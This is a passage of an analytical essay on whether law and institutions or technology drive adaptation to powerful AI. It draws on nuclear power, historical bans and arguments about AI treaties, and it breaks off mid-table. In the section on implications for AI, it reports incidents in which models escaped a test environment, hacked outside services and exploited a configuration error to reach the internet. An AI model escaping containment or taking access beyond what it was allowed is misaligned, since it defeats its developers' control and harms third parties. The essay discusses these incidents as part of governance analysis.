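# Law, Institutions and Technology as Means of Adapting to Powerful AI

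## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Arguments about how to prepare for powerful artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on an older view about technology in general, that people shape their future mainly through laws, institutions and customs, and only slightly through the technologies they build. A country that accepts this view will worry less about which AI systems engineers produce and more about its courts, regulators, schools, insurers and the ways people use AI. Lelia Green states the view bluntly in *Technological determinism is wrong*, arguing that technology is "only ever a second-order factor" and that culture is always the key to change.

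Nuclear power in France and Germany illustrates what such writers mean. In 2025 French reactors generated 373.0 of the country's 547.5 terawatt-hours of electricity, about 68%, according to *BE 2025*, the annual review by the French grid operator RTE. German reactors generated none that year, although they had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity in 2000, based on figures in *Stromerzeugung und -verbrauch in Deutschland* (2026), a table from the German energy industry association BDEW. Wind (26.3%), solar (18.0%), gas (17.0%) and brown coal (14.6%) are now Germany's largest sources of electricity, according to AG Energiebilanzen's *Struktur der Stromerzeugung in Deutschland 2025* (2026).

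Engineering doesn't explain the split. Both countries started from the pressurised-water reactor of the American firm Westinghouse. France decided in 1974 to expand nuclear power with Westinghouse technology (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in France*), and Siemens built its first reactors of this type with Westinghouse before developing its own (Bayern Innovativ). From 1991 the French and German industries worked together on a successor, the EPR, based mainly on the French N4 and German Konvoi designs (KTG, 2023). An EPR at Flamanville joined the French grid in December 2024, twenty months after Germany switched off its last reactors.

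The politics did differ. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2023) traces the German exit to decades of protest, which grew stronger after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Germany built no new commercial reactors after 1989. After 1998, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities on a limit on how much more electricity their reactors could generate, under which the last would close in 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed that decision in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023, although polls shortly beforehand found that about two thirds of Germans opposed the shutdown.

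The comparison is imperfect, partly because Germany also built boiling-water reactors, a different type whose history Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes. More importantly, the two countries had different alternatives. France in the early 1970s met 70% of its energy needs with imported oil, while West Germany had abundant coal, as Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* points out. So geology probably explains some of the divergence, and law and custom explain the rest.

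A legal decision can also become physically hard to reverse. In June 2026, former managers of German nuclear plants told their government that a restart was technically feasible and that only nuclear law was deterring outside investors (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They are hardly neutral, and they rely on a study that a pro-nuclear group helped to prepare. Chancellor Friedrich Merz agrees that the nuclear exit was a serious strategic mistake, but *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*, from the Estonian broadcaster ERR, calls a restart unlikely because of cost and of technical and regulatory obstacles. Parliament could change the statute in a few weeks, but rebuilding what crews have already dismantled would take years.

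### The terms

Technology is more than knowledge. In *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*, Benkler defines it as "congealed practical knowledge embedded in material culture". For example, economists had worked out the theory behind modern finance by the mid-1970s, but bankers could not use it to calculate a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company with borrowed money) until the personal computer and the spreadsheet arrived in the early 1980s.

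The standard definition of institutions comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who called them "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction" in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993). They consist of formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal constraints such as conventions and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations, such as firms, parties and universities, to the players. People ordinarily use the word more loosely, to mean any lasting set of rules together with the bodies that apply them, such as courts, parliaments, markets, unions and professions. The looser sense is more useful for AI, since a rule that nobody applies has little effect.

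Law is the set of rules that a state makes and enforces through its courts. A norm is an unwritten rule that people maintain through approval and disapproval. For example, no statute requires scientists to share credit with colleagues, but those who never do will have trouble finding people to work with.

Adaptation means changes in law, organisation, custom or defences that alter how a given level of AI capability affects a society. A bank that starts ringing customers back before large transfers, because fraudsters can now imitate voices with AI, has adapted without any change to the AI.

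Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that societies must adapt to its requirements. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Ibo van de Poel identifies two assumptions in this view. The first is that technology develops according to its own laws, with little or no room for human choice. The second is that its impact on society is fixed. Much of the disagreement over AI policy depends on the fact that a person can accept either assumption and reject the other.

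### Four decisions inside one claim

To say that people shape their future through law "rather than technology" runs together four decisions:

- what anyone invents at all
- how engineers design it
- how people use it, or whether they use it
- who gains from it

In the nuclear case, physicists had settled the first question long before 1974. Westinghouse, Siemens and Framatome worked on the second with the safety authorities of two countries. France and Germany answered the third differently. The fourth can still be debated every year. France's net electricity exports in 2025 were worth €5.4 billion, according to RTE, and tariffs, taxes and ownership determine how much of such a sum reaches customers, the treasury or the utility. With AI, the corresponding questions are whether anyone trains systems that can do entire jobs, whether developers build them to assist or replace workers, whether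 a hospital or a police force may use them, and who gets the profit.

Evidence about one of these decisions transfers poorly to the others. Germany's exit from nuclear power is good evidence that a rich democracy can stop using a technology that works, but almost no evidence that a country could have prevented the invention of the reactor.

Benkler draws on Bartholomew Watson's research into retailing, in which barcodes and optical scanners gave large chains such an advantage over small grocers that the chains grew in very different market economies. Local rules affected the use of the technology less than one might expect, but they had a large effect on who gained from it. American chains squeezed both workers and suppliers. Danish and German chains shared the gains with both, while in Britain and France workers did well and suppliers lost out. Benkler attributes these differences to the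 political coalitions that retailers had to form to deal with labour law, zoning and other local constraints. Judged only by the growth of the chains, the case would seem to support technological determinism, even though the differing results for workers count against it.

Design is harder to judge. Benkler suggests that German labour institutions push engineers towards "cobots", robots that work alongside people, while American and Japanese conditions push them towards robots that replace people. But he presents this as a possible path and leaves open which kind will win in world markets.

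### Two routes to the same conclusion

People arrive at the claim that law and custom matter most from two starting points, and the two are incompatible.

Suppose first that nobody can choose technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize, hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides now. Add to this that the social effects remain open, and law and custom are all that is left to choose. This route accepts the first of van de Poel's two assumptions and rejects the second. (The added step is not one that Barnett and colleagues take. They expect certain social structures to emerge regardless of cultural choices, too.)

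It is not obvious how to defend that added step. If competition between countries dictates which machines they build, it may also dictate their laws. A country that refuses a profitable machine may fall behind its rivals, but so may a country whose taxes drive the machine's owners abroad. The barcode case suggests that countries have more freedom in setting rules about sharing gains than in deciding whether to adopt a technology, since Danish retailers survived while paying workers and suppliers more of the proceeds. But this is evidence from one industry, whose shops could not move to another country as software companies more easily can.

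The other route starts from the opposite premise, that technology can be shaped and that people decide through their institutions what it becomes and does. Green argues for this by tracing the computer to the political anxieties of the Cold War, which drove unprecedented investment. Drago, replying to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, similarly argues that societies can advance some technologies ahead of others. Daron Acemoglu's Nobel lecture in economics and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* take broadly the same view.

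This second route supports the first half of the claim, that law and custom matter a great deal, but undermines the second half, that the technologies people build matter only slightly. If people can steer invention and design, then building a particular technology is itself a way to shape the future, and perhaps a powerful one. For example, an engineer who makes a robot that needs a human partner has done something that a labour law might otherwise have had to do.

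The difference shows up in practice when someone proposes a limit on AI development, such as requiring companies to get a licence before they train a model above a certain size. A person on the first route expects the model to appear anyway, elsewhere or a little later. On that view, the licence means losing some benefits, falling behind whoever ignores it, and using up political effort that could have gone into retraining, taxation or defences against misuse. A person on the second route sees the licence as another familiar kind of rule. Patents, subsidies and military contracts already steer research, so declining to regulate isn't neutral either, because it leaves the steering to whoever pays for the research now.

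Neither premise settles the matter alone. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable could still want a two-year delay if schools and regulators would use the time well, and someone who thinks it is malleable could find this particular licence badly drafted. But limits on development are easier to justify if AI is malleable than if it is inevitable, which is why two people can agree that "institutions matter most" and still vote differently on the bill.

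Van de Poel favours a position between the two, on which technology and society evolve together and neither fully determines the other. He connects it with a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time people do know, it is so entrenched that change is hard or impossible. Benkler holds that technology constrains people in the short to middle term and responds to their choices over the middle to long term. His account fits with Collingridge's, despite the apparently opposite order, if Collingridge is describing the life of one technology and Benkler a succession of them. For example, a city that has laid out its suburbs for cars is stuck with cars for decades, though it can influence what replaces them.

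For AI, this would make each route right at a different time. A regulator dealing with a model already in use has to take most of its properties as given and adapt around them. The design of later systems is less settled, and so is the knowledge needed to improve it.

### What "main" could mean

The word "mainly" adds a separate difficulty because it implies a ranking. Austen and O'Connell report in *Nobel Laureate Douglass North's work leaves a strong legacy for economics* that North considered institutions more important for economic performance than changes in technology. The table below uses invented numbers for living standards on some index to show why such a ranking depends on what one compares.

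| | Weaker institutions | Stronger institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Older technology | 10 | 20 |
| Newer technology | 40 | 160 |

Of two countries today with access to the same newer technology, one stands at 40 and the other at 160. Institutions explain the whole fourfold gap because the technology is the same. A well-governed country compared with its own past has risen eightfold, from 20 to 160, and technology explains the whole rise because the country's institutions were strong throughout. Both calculations are correct, but each attributes the whole difference to one factor because the other is held constant.

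The problem is worse for shares of the total gain, which is 150 points from the worst cell to the best. If the new technology comes first, it adds 30 points and better institutions then add 120, so institutions account for 80% of the gain. If institutions improve first, they add 10 points and the technology then adds 140, so institutions account for about 7%. Counting in doublings reduces this contrast but doesn't remove it. Of the four doublings between 10 and 160, institutions get two in the first order and one in the second. Most of the gain (110 of the 150 points) appears only when both changes happen together, and there is no fact about which of them it belongs to.

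In actual history, unlike in the table, technology and institutions both keep changing. North observes that for about 200 of the past 250 years growth hardly spread beyond Western Europe and Britain's overseas offshoots. Other countries could in principle have copied the machines, which suggests that institutions mattered, but poorer countries often worked with older machines, so a comparison between countries partly reflects differences in technology. He also places modern growth in the last 35 minutes of a 24-hour clock that starts with the invention of agriculture. That timing favours technology, except that laws, markets and attitudes to science changed over the same period. In North's own account of production costs, technology and institutions together determine the cost of making things and the cost of transacting, which means specifying what people exchange and enforcing the bargain.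 John Wallis and North estimated that transactions took up 45% of American national product in 1970.

The table also reflects the assumption that newer technology always helps. If the 40 were a 5, a country with weak institutions would be worse off with the new technology than without it, while a well-governed one would still reach 160. Institutions would then determine whether the technology does good or harm, which is a much stronger sense of "main" than a percentage share. Many people who stress adaptation to AI seem to mean something like this. But both cells in the lower row could also be 5. With a technology that dangerous, good institutions would help only if they kept the country in the upper row, and the two routes disagree about whether they can.

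### Causes and levers

A cause is anything that makes a difference to an outcome, and a lever is a cause that people can deliberately change. France's lack of oil in 1974 was a cause of its nuclear programme that no minister could change, while the order for 16 reactors that year was a lever. Given this distinction, a modest version of the claim is compatible with the arithmetic above. Technology could account for most of the change in living standards over two centuries while law remained the main thing a parliament could change. On that reading, "people shape their future mainly through law" describes where people have choices and leaves open whether law or technology has the larger effect.

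The modest version can still be false, because institutions are not always easy to change. North, who is fairly pessimistic about this, argues that people with bargaining power write the formal rules to serve their own interests, that beliefs pass from one generation to the next, and that most societies in history got "stuck" with arrangements that did not let them trade and specialise on a large scale. An institution can therefore have a large effect on outcomes and still be hard to change deliberately. The German case shows that some parts of an institution can change much faster than others. Governments changed the legal timetable for nuclear power twice within about a year, in 2010 and 2011, whereas the movement that made the exit politically possible had been growing since the 1970s.

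The relative strength of law and design also depends on who is using them, and "people" in the original claim covers both parliaments and AI developers. A single developer can't pass a liability law as a parliament can, but it can choose what to build, so design may well be the stronger option for its engineers.

The claim has to be tested separately for each decision, because each needs different evidence. For use and for gains, the best evidence comes from countries that had the same technology under different rules, as with reactors and barcodes. If outcomes converged anyway, the rules had little effect. Such comparisons are of little help for invention, because an invention made in one country soon becomes available in the rest. The best evidence there comes from attempts to prevent or redirect a technology that offered someone a large advantage. A ban on something that nobody much wanted,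 or that had a cheap substitute, proves little. In every case, the rule must also be one that people could have chosen differently at the time. Otherwise the test shows that the rule affected the outcome, but not that people could have used it to change the outcome.

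## Whether law can stop a technology from being built

Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail whenever its benefits are large enough. Their October 2025 essay is also a job advertisement, ending with an invitation for software engineers to join Mechanize, which exists to automate the whole economy. The argument still deserves a careful answer, because the view that societies can only adapt to AI, and never decline it, depends on something like this argument being true.

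### Discovery and convergence

Inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built jet engines in the late 1930s, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay concludes that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, and applies this to AI. Judging by the chip maker Nvidia's revenue, enough computing power to train GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

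Without Bell, the world would have had Gray's telephone, so a law that stops one inventor or one company achieves little. Simultaneous inventions are much weaker evidence about whether a law could stop everyone. Hall and Héroult both lived in countries that granted patents and allowed aluminum smelting, so we can't tell from their success in the same year what would have happened if both countries had banned it. The examples also include only things that somebody invented, because inventions that were possible but never made leave no patent filings to compare.

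Societies that had never met also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids, wove cotton and used money. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They also list shared institutions, including a monarch, a hereditary nobility, officials who collected taxes and a standing army, so the essay does not support the view that technology is fixed while law is free.

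The same writers seem to allow more room for law on other questions. Drago quotes another Mechanize post, which predicts that people will share widely in the wealth from full automation, on the grounds that the rich would have abolished progressive taxation long ago if they could. Barnett, writing on his own earlier in 2025, would not rule out that people eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, so he evidently regards the division of the gains as less settled than the technology. In a piece on selfishness, he also wrote that nobody can change people's preferences by much, but that a society can hope for a system that channels selfish motives towards the social good, which is what legislation tries to do. The tax argument, however, relies on a balance of power between rich and poor that currently favours redistribution, and full automation could change that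 balance.

The rest of the argument draws on past attempts to restrain technologies. On this view, a country's decision to give up nuclear power is weak evidence that restraint works, because the country can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons are a fairer test because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but that delaying it or regulating its use may be possible. This concession matters a great deal for adaptation, because most of what regulators do is delay technologies and set rules for their use.

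### How competition pushes societies to adopt

The essay only briefly explains why competition should defeat restraint. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked out a mechanism in his doctoral research and explained it in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He was answering scholars who say that technology merely opens a door. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes this metaphor from the historian Alex Roland and counts two human decisions in it, to invent the technology and to use it. Dafoe accepts that technology only opens the door, but adds that military and economic competition then forces people through it.

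Societies need resources to survive, and one of them may adopt a technology that makes it richer or better armed. The others are free to ignore the technology, but those that do gradually lose resources to the adopter. Eventually most of the surviving societies use it, even if many of their people would have preferred a world without it. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram puts the same idea in terms of probability, writing that a higher level of technology raises the chance that a culture or state will survive conflict and competition.

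The size of the advantage a technology gives determines how long a society can refuse to adopt it. Suppose two neighbouring countries start with equal economies and one adopts a machine that adds a percentage point to its annual growth. Its economy will be about 10% larger than its neighbour's after ten years, which the neighbour can ignore, and 2.7 times as large after a century. If the machine adds ten points instead, the economy will be 2.6 times as large within ten years. The neighbour's legislators would then have perhaps two elections in which to reconsider, rather than three generations.

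Actual defeat can be rare because governments try to anticipate it. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that stronger competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, to avoid attack or coercion. They also point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology from abroad. The mechanism therefore mainly explains how existing technology spreads. It applies to invention only where governments expect a rival to develop a technology first. The United States, for example, began to build an atomic bomb fearing that Germany would build one first.

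Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japanese weapons fell far behind European ones, though Dafoe overstated the loss when he told 80,000 Hours that the Japanese eventually forgot the technology. Lords kept matchlock guns throughout the period, and farmers fired them at wild animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

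Japan's policy lasted about two centuries, although it is usually told as a story of failed restraint. The sea protected Japan, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin observed, and a kingdom on the Asian steppes would have had far less time. The pressure of military competition therefore depends on how exposed a society is. It also depends on the period, and Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although claims about national security still influence domestic politics. Competition explains broad patterns better than specific choices. It may explain why every great power has railways, but not the route of any particular line. Researchers tend to find human choice when they study individual decisions and constraint when they study centuries.

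A society that abstains from a technology falls behind if its rivals adopt it, but nobody falls behind if they all abstain. This mechanism therefore predicts that one-sided restraint will fail, but a joint ban can survive if its members can detect and punish cheating. Barnett and colleagues conflate the two cases when they move from the claim that no nation can viably refuse AI to the claim that humanity can't.

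### Five attempts at restraint

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Kennedy had reason to exaggerate, because he wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests, but many more than nine countries have had the industry to build a bomb. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked on one and gave up, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number low through inspections and a promise of assistance with civilian nuclear power. American alliances probably contributed as much, since American protection partly substitutes for having a bomb. That weakens the claim that nuclear weapons have no substitute, at least for Germany or Japan.

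The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came too late to prevent nuclear weapons from being built. All five of the nuclear powers it recognises had tested a bomb before it opened for signature. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

**Human cloning.** Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has since credibly reported a cloned human baby. Many countries prohibit the attempt, but the United States has no federal statute against it, so some of the restraint must come from disapproval among doctors and scientists and from the risk to the child. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Barnett and colleagues call cloning an apparently genuine counterexample but discount it, because a country that cloned its most gifted citizens would wait decades for any benefit. They are right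 that this makes cloning a weak test, since a ban is easy to keep when nobody gives up much by obeying it.

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the government decrypt calls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years but never charged him. Supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules didn't cover, and readers overseas scanned it back into computers. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code was speech under the Constitution, which weakened the legal basis for the export controls. By 2000 the government had dropped most of them.

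The British Parliament banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774, and had already forbidden skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Within about ten years a mill near Düsseldorf was spinning cotton on machines copied from Richard Arkwright's. Samuel Slater, who had learned the designs as an apprentice in Derbyshire, reproduced them in Rhode Island in 1790. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machines in 1843. It had been trying to keep a technology at home, which is harder than enforcing a general prohibition because every foreign government favoured the smugglers.

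**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the treaty has eliminated nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, gave poorer countries extra time and money, and applied to a small number of large producers. The largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

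| Case | Advantage to a country or firm that breaks ranks | Substitutes | Actors able to do it | Visibility of inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Large and quick | Partial, through alliances | Dozens of states | High: enrichment plants, reactors, tests | Slow spread, nine nuclear states |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Yes, other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Low | No credible report of a cloned baby |
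| Encryption | Large for users | Few | Anyone with a computer | Almost none | Controls mostly gone by 2000 |
| British machinery | Large, over decades | Older hand methods | Any skilled mechanic who had seen it | Low: designs in workers' heads | Copies abroad within about ten years |
| CFCs | Small once replacements existed | Good | A few large producers | High: factories, traces in the air | Nearly complete phase-out |

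CFCs and cloning fit Mechanize's thesis because breaking the rules brought little gain. Encryption and cotton machinery fit it too. Nuclear weapons are hard for any position to explain, because they offered a large advantage and law limited the later bombs even though it didn't prevent the first ones. The obvious difference from encryption is that a state that wants a bomb must build plants that inspectors and satellites can find, while the encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk.

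A ban is less likely to last when more actors are able to break it. Suppose that each such actor has a 2% chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. With three actors, the chance that the ban lasts ten years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With thirty, it is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If inspections and penalties cut each actor's annual chance to 0.1%, a ban with thirty actors has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a country that breaks the ban gives its neighbours a reason to follow, but the example shows how enforcement can make up for a large number of actors.

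Five cases can't separate four conditions, especially when the conditions go together. Technologies that need bulky equipment also tend to have few producers.

The essay's remaining example, the attempt by Catholic monarchies to control printing through licences and censorship, is mostly about restricting how a technology is used rather than stopping it from being built. Those rulers objected to Protestant books more than to printing, and they used presses themselves. Francis I of France did ban all printing in 1535, but he soon suspended the ban.

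### Whether the thesis can be wrong

Drago notices that the essay first claims that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later limits this claim to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. He has good counterexamples to the general claim. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long paved roads, but had no carts. The Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years.

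The usual explanation for the missing carts is that Mesoamerica had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. A defender of Mechanize could answer that the wheel was worth less to a society with porters and mountains than to one with oxen and plains. That may well be true, but it invites Drago's main charge, that nobody could refute the thesis because its defenders judge whether a technology was decisive by whether people developed it.

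The charge is fair to the extent that the essay measures a technology's advantage only by what people did. To fix this, someone could estimate beforehand how much a technology would add to a country's output or military strength within ten years, then check whether restraint held. The remark about cloning already makes a crude estimate of this kind, because it relies on the fact that children take decades to grow up, which is true whether or not anyone practices cloning.

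Nuclear weapons disprove the prediction that every capable country will acquire a decisive technology, since most capable countries have no bomb, but they bear out the weaker prediction that somebody will. If a single AI system could transform or endanger the world by itself, the important question is whether anyone will build it. If the danger instead grows with the number of developers, as it might with AI that helps people make biological weapons, the number who build it matters more, and the nuclear record is fairly encouraging.

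Other critics of the essay have pointed to moments when one person's decision mattered enormously. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. This is good evidence against the idea that individual choices make no difference in the end. But Petrov's decision affected the use of missiles that already existed, and by then no single officer could have stopped the superpowers from building them.

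A more ambitious reply is that humanity's ability to coordinate is changing. Tribes became states and states formed alliances, so a civilisation that can decline a tempting technology may be possible even if none has existed so far. Arguments from past failures don't rule this out. But such a change might take a century or more, and companies are already building the technology Barnett and colleagues are writing about.

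Drago also accuses Mechanize of behaving as though its own thesis were false, since a company that believed full automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This seems too hasty, because Mechanize's essay says that people can hasten the outcome or wait for others to, and recruiting engineers to hasten it is consistent with that. But the company then can't treat timing as unimportant. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, makes this point with the end of the British Empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but when India became independent, millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Independence may have been coming in every case, but few Indians would say that the way it came made no difference. The reply also acknowledges that delay has victims, such as people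 who die in accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented.

The best-supported claim is the narrower one, that a country acting alone will struggle to forgo a technology that gives its rivals a large and quick advantage. The essay doesn't establish that countries acting together must fail, and its concession that law can delay a technology still leaves law a substantial role.

### What this implies for AI

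OpenAI voluntarily halted some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

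The second halt came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption only on 23 October and now bars internet access while training its most advanced models.

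These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a couple of weeks and stay in business. They are poor evidence about what law can do, since OpenAI chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. They also do not test Dafoe's mechanism as a year-long pause would, because eleven days is too short for a rival to gain much.

The pauses differ from most of the historical cases because a developer that loses control of a model may be among the victims, whereas breaking a ban on CFCs or encryption carried little physical danger for the person who broke it. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a new model if it stays under control and loses 100 if it doesn't. Building it is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 10/110, or about 9%. A company that puts the chance at 20% will hold back without any law, and one that puts it at 1% will go ahead. Better evidence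 of danger could therefore produce restraint that no treaty would achieve. But the most optimistic developer determines how soon the model is built, and if a failure anywhere would hurt everyone, a cautious company gains less safety by abstaining. This is a reason for binding rules, which also apply to the optimists.

On the conditions in the table, AI has something in common with both nuclear weapons and encryption. Few actors work at the frontier. Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven very large American companies and a handful of others, and Drago emphasises how few people can improve the best models, citing Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one researcher. Training also needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But a finished model is a file, and once somebody publishes or steals it, controlling it is much more like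 controlling PGP.

The number of actors will probably grow, too. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cheaper computing makes a breakthrough in AI more likely, because any doctoral student can then run the experiments. If so, a limit on training gets harder to enforce each year, and a government that waits until it is certain of the danger may have many more developers to supervise.

The main disagreement is over the size of the advantage. Barnett and colleagues think that any nation which declines AI will quickly fall far behind. That may be true of AI as a whole, but hardly anyone proposes giving up all of it. A country that stopped at today's models could still use them in its hospitals, factories and armed forces, so the relevant comparison is between those models and the next ones. If the next ones are only somewhat better, existing AI is a fair substitute and a country loses little by stopping,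 but if they can replace most researchers and engineers, there is no substitute and the temptation to cheat is enormous. Supporters of a ban should therefore expect it to be harder to keep the more powerful they think the forbidden system would be.

Military competition adds to the pressure. Jedlička notes that the current American government sees its AI industry as critical to continuing military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. On Dafoe's account, a limit that binds only one of the two countries will fail.

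Some proposals to stop fit these conditions much better than others. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. No leading developer paused. The letter named no penalty, and each company that paused would have fallen behind any that continued. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the voluntary pause, a prohibition would bind every developer, but an inspector can't tell from looking at a half-trained model whether it will be superintelligent.

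A workable treaty would have to limit something measurable, most likely the computing power used for training. Such a limit would also block some harmless and useful systems, which would make the treaty harder to accept. Governments would have to tighten the limit regularly, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A government might accept these drawbacks if it believed that superintelligence was likely to escape anyone's control, including its own, but not if it expected to control superintelligence and use it to win a war.

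Past treaties suggest that an AI treaty would also need incentives to join and a system of inspection. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and provided funding to poorer countries that joined. An AI treaty might offer its members access to chips and a share in the benefits of the systems that remain legal. Inspection would matter even more than it did for CFCs, because illegal training runs can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere, as CFC emissions can. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history until the country collapsed.

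## How law and prices change the direction of invention

A government that can't keep a technology from existing may still be able to influence which version of it engineers build. Economists call the theory of how this works directed technical change. Its premise is that because research costs money, inventors and their employers choose projects partly by how much they expect each project to earn.

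A device that saves a driver 100 litres of petrol a year saves €150 when petrol is €1.50 a litre and €200 when it is €2. If the inventor has to recover €30 million and can charge each buyer one year's savings, the project breaks even at 200,000 buyers at the lower petrol price and 150,000 at the higher one. A fuel tax raises the saving per buyer, an efficiency standard for new cars raises the number of buyers, and a research grant cuts the €30 million. All three make the project more attractive relative to others the inventor could work on.

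Prices and market size can also encourage different kinds of invention. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that inventors try to economise on whatever has become expensive. But an expensive input is often scarce, so few customers use it. In models that the economist Daron Acemoglu developed from the late 1990s, the result depends on how easily one input can replace another. If replacement is hard, inventors try to get more out of the scarce input. If it is easy, market size has the stronger effect, and inventors keep improving the input that most people already use.

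A dominant technology can stay dominant because it attracts most of the research. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012) concluded that a temporary tax and subsidy can overcome this problem in energy if clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, because once clean energy has caught up, inventors will keep improving it without help.

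### The frontier in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture

Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) connects the direction of invention to who gains from it. He draws a curve, which he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier, to show which combinations of welfare for poorer and richer people a society can reach through its institutions and its choice of technology. The horizontal axis shows the welfare of poorer people, roughly those who live from ordinary wages, and the vertical axis shows the welfare of richer people, such as capital owners and managers.

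A move along the frontier makes one group better off at the other's expense. Weaker unions can cause such a move without any change in the machines used, and investment in automation can cause one by changing the machines. A shift of the frontier changes what is possible for both groups. Secure property rights shift it outward by encouraging people to invest, while monopoly and forced labour shift it inward.

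In the lecture's simple model, output depends on capital and on how hard people work, and people work less when owners take a larger part of their pay through monopoly power or coercion. The table below applies the model with the values from the lecture's charts, one unit each of capital and labour. The workers' figures are net of the effort they put in.

| Situation | Owners | Workers |
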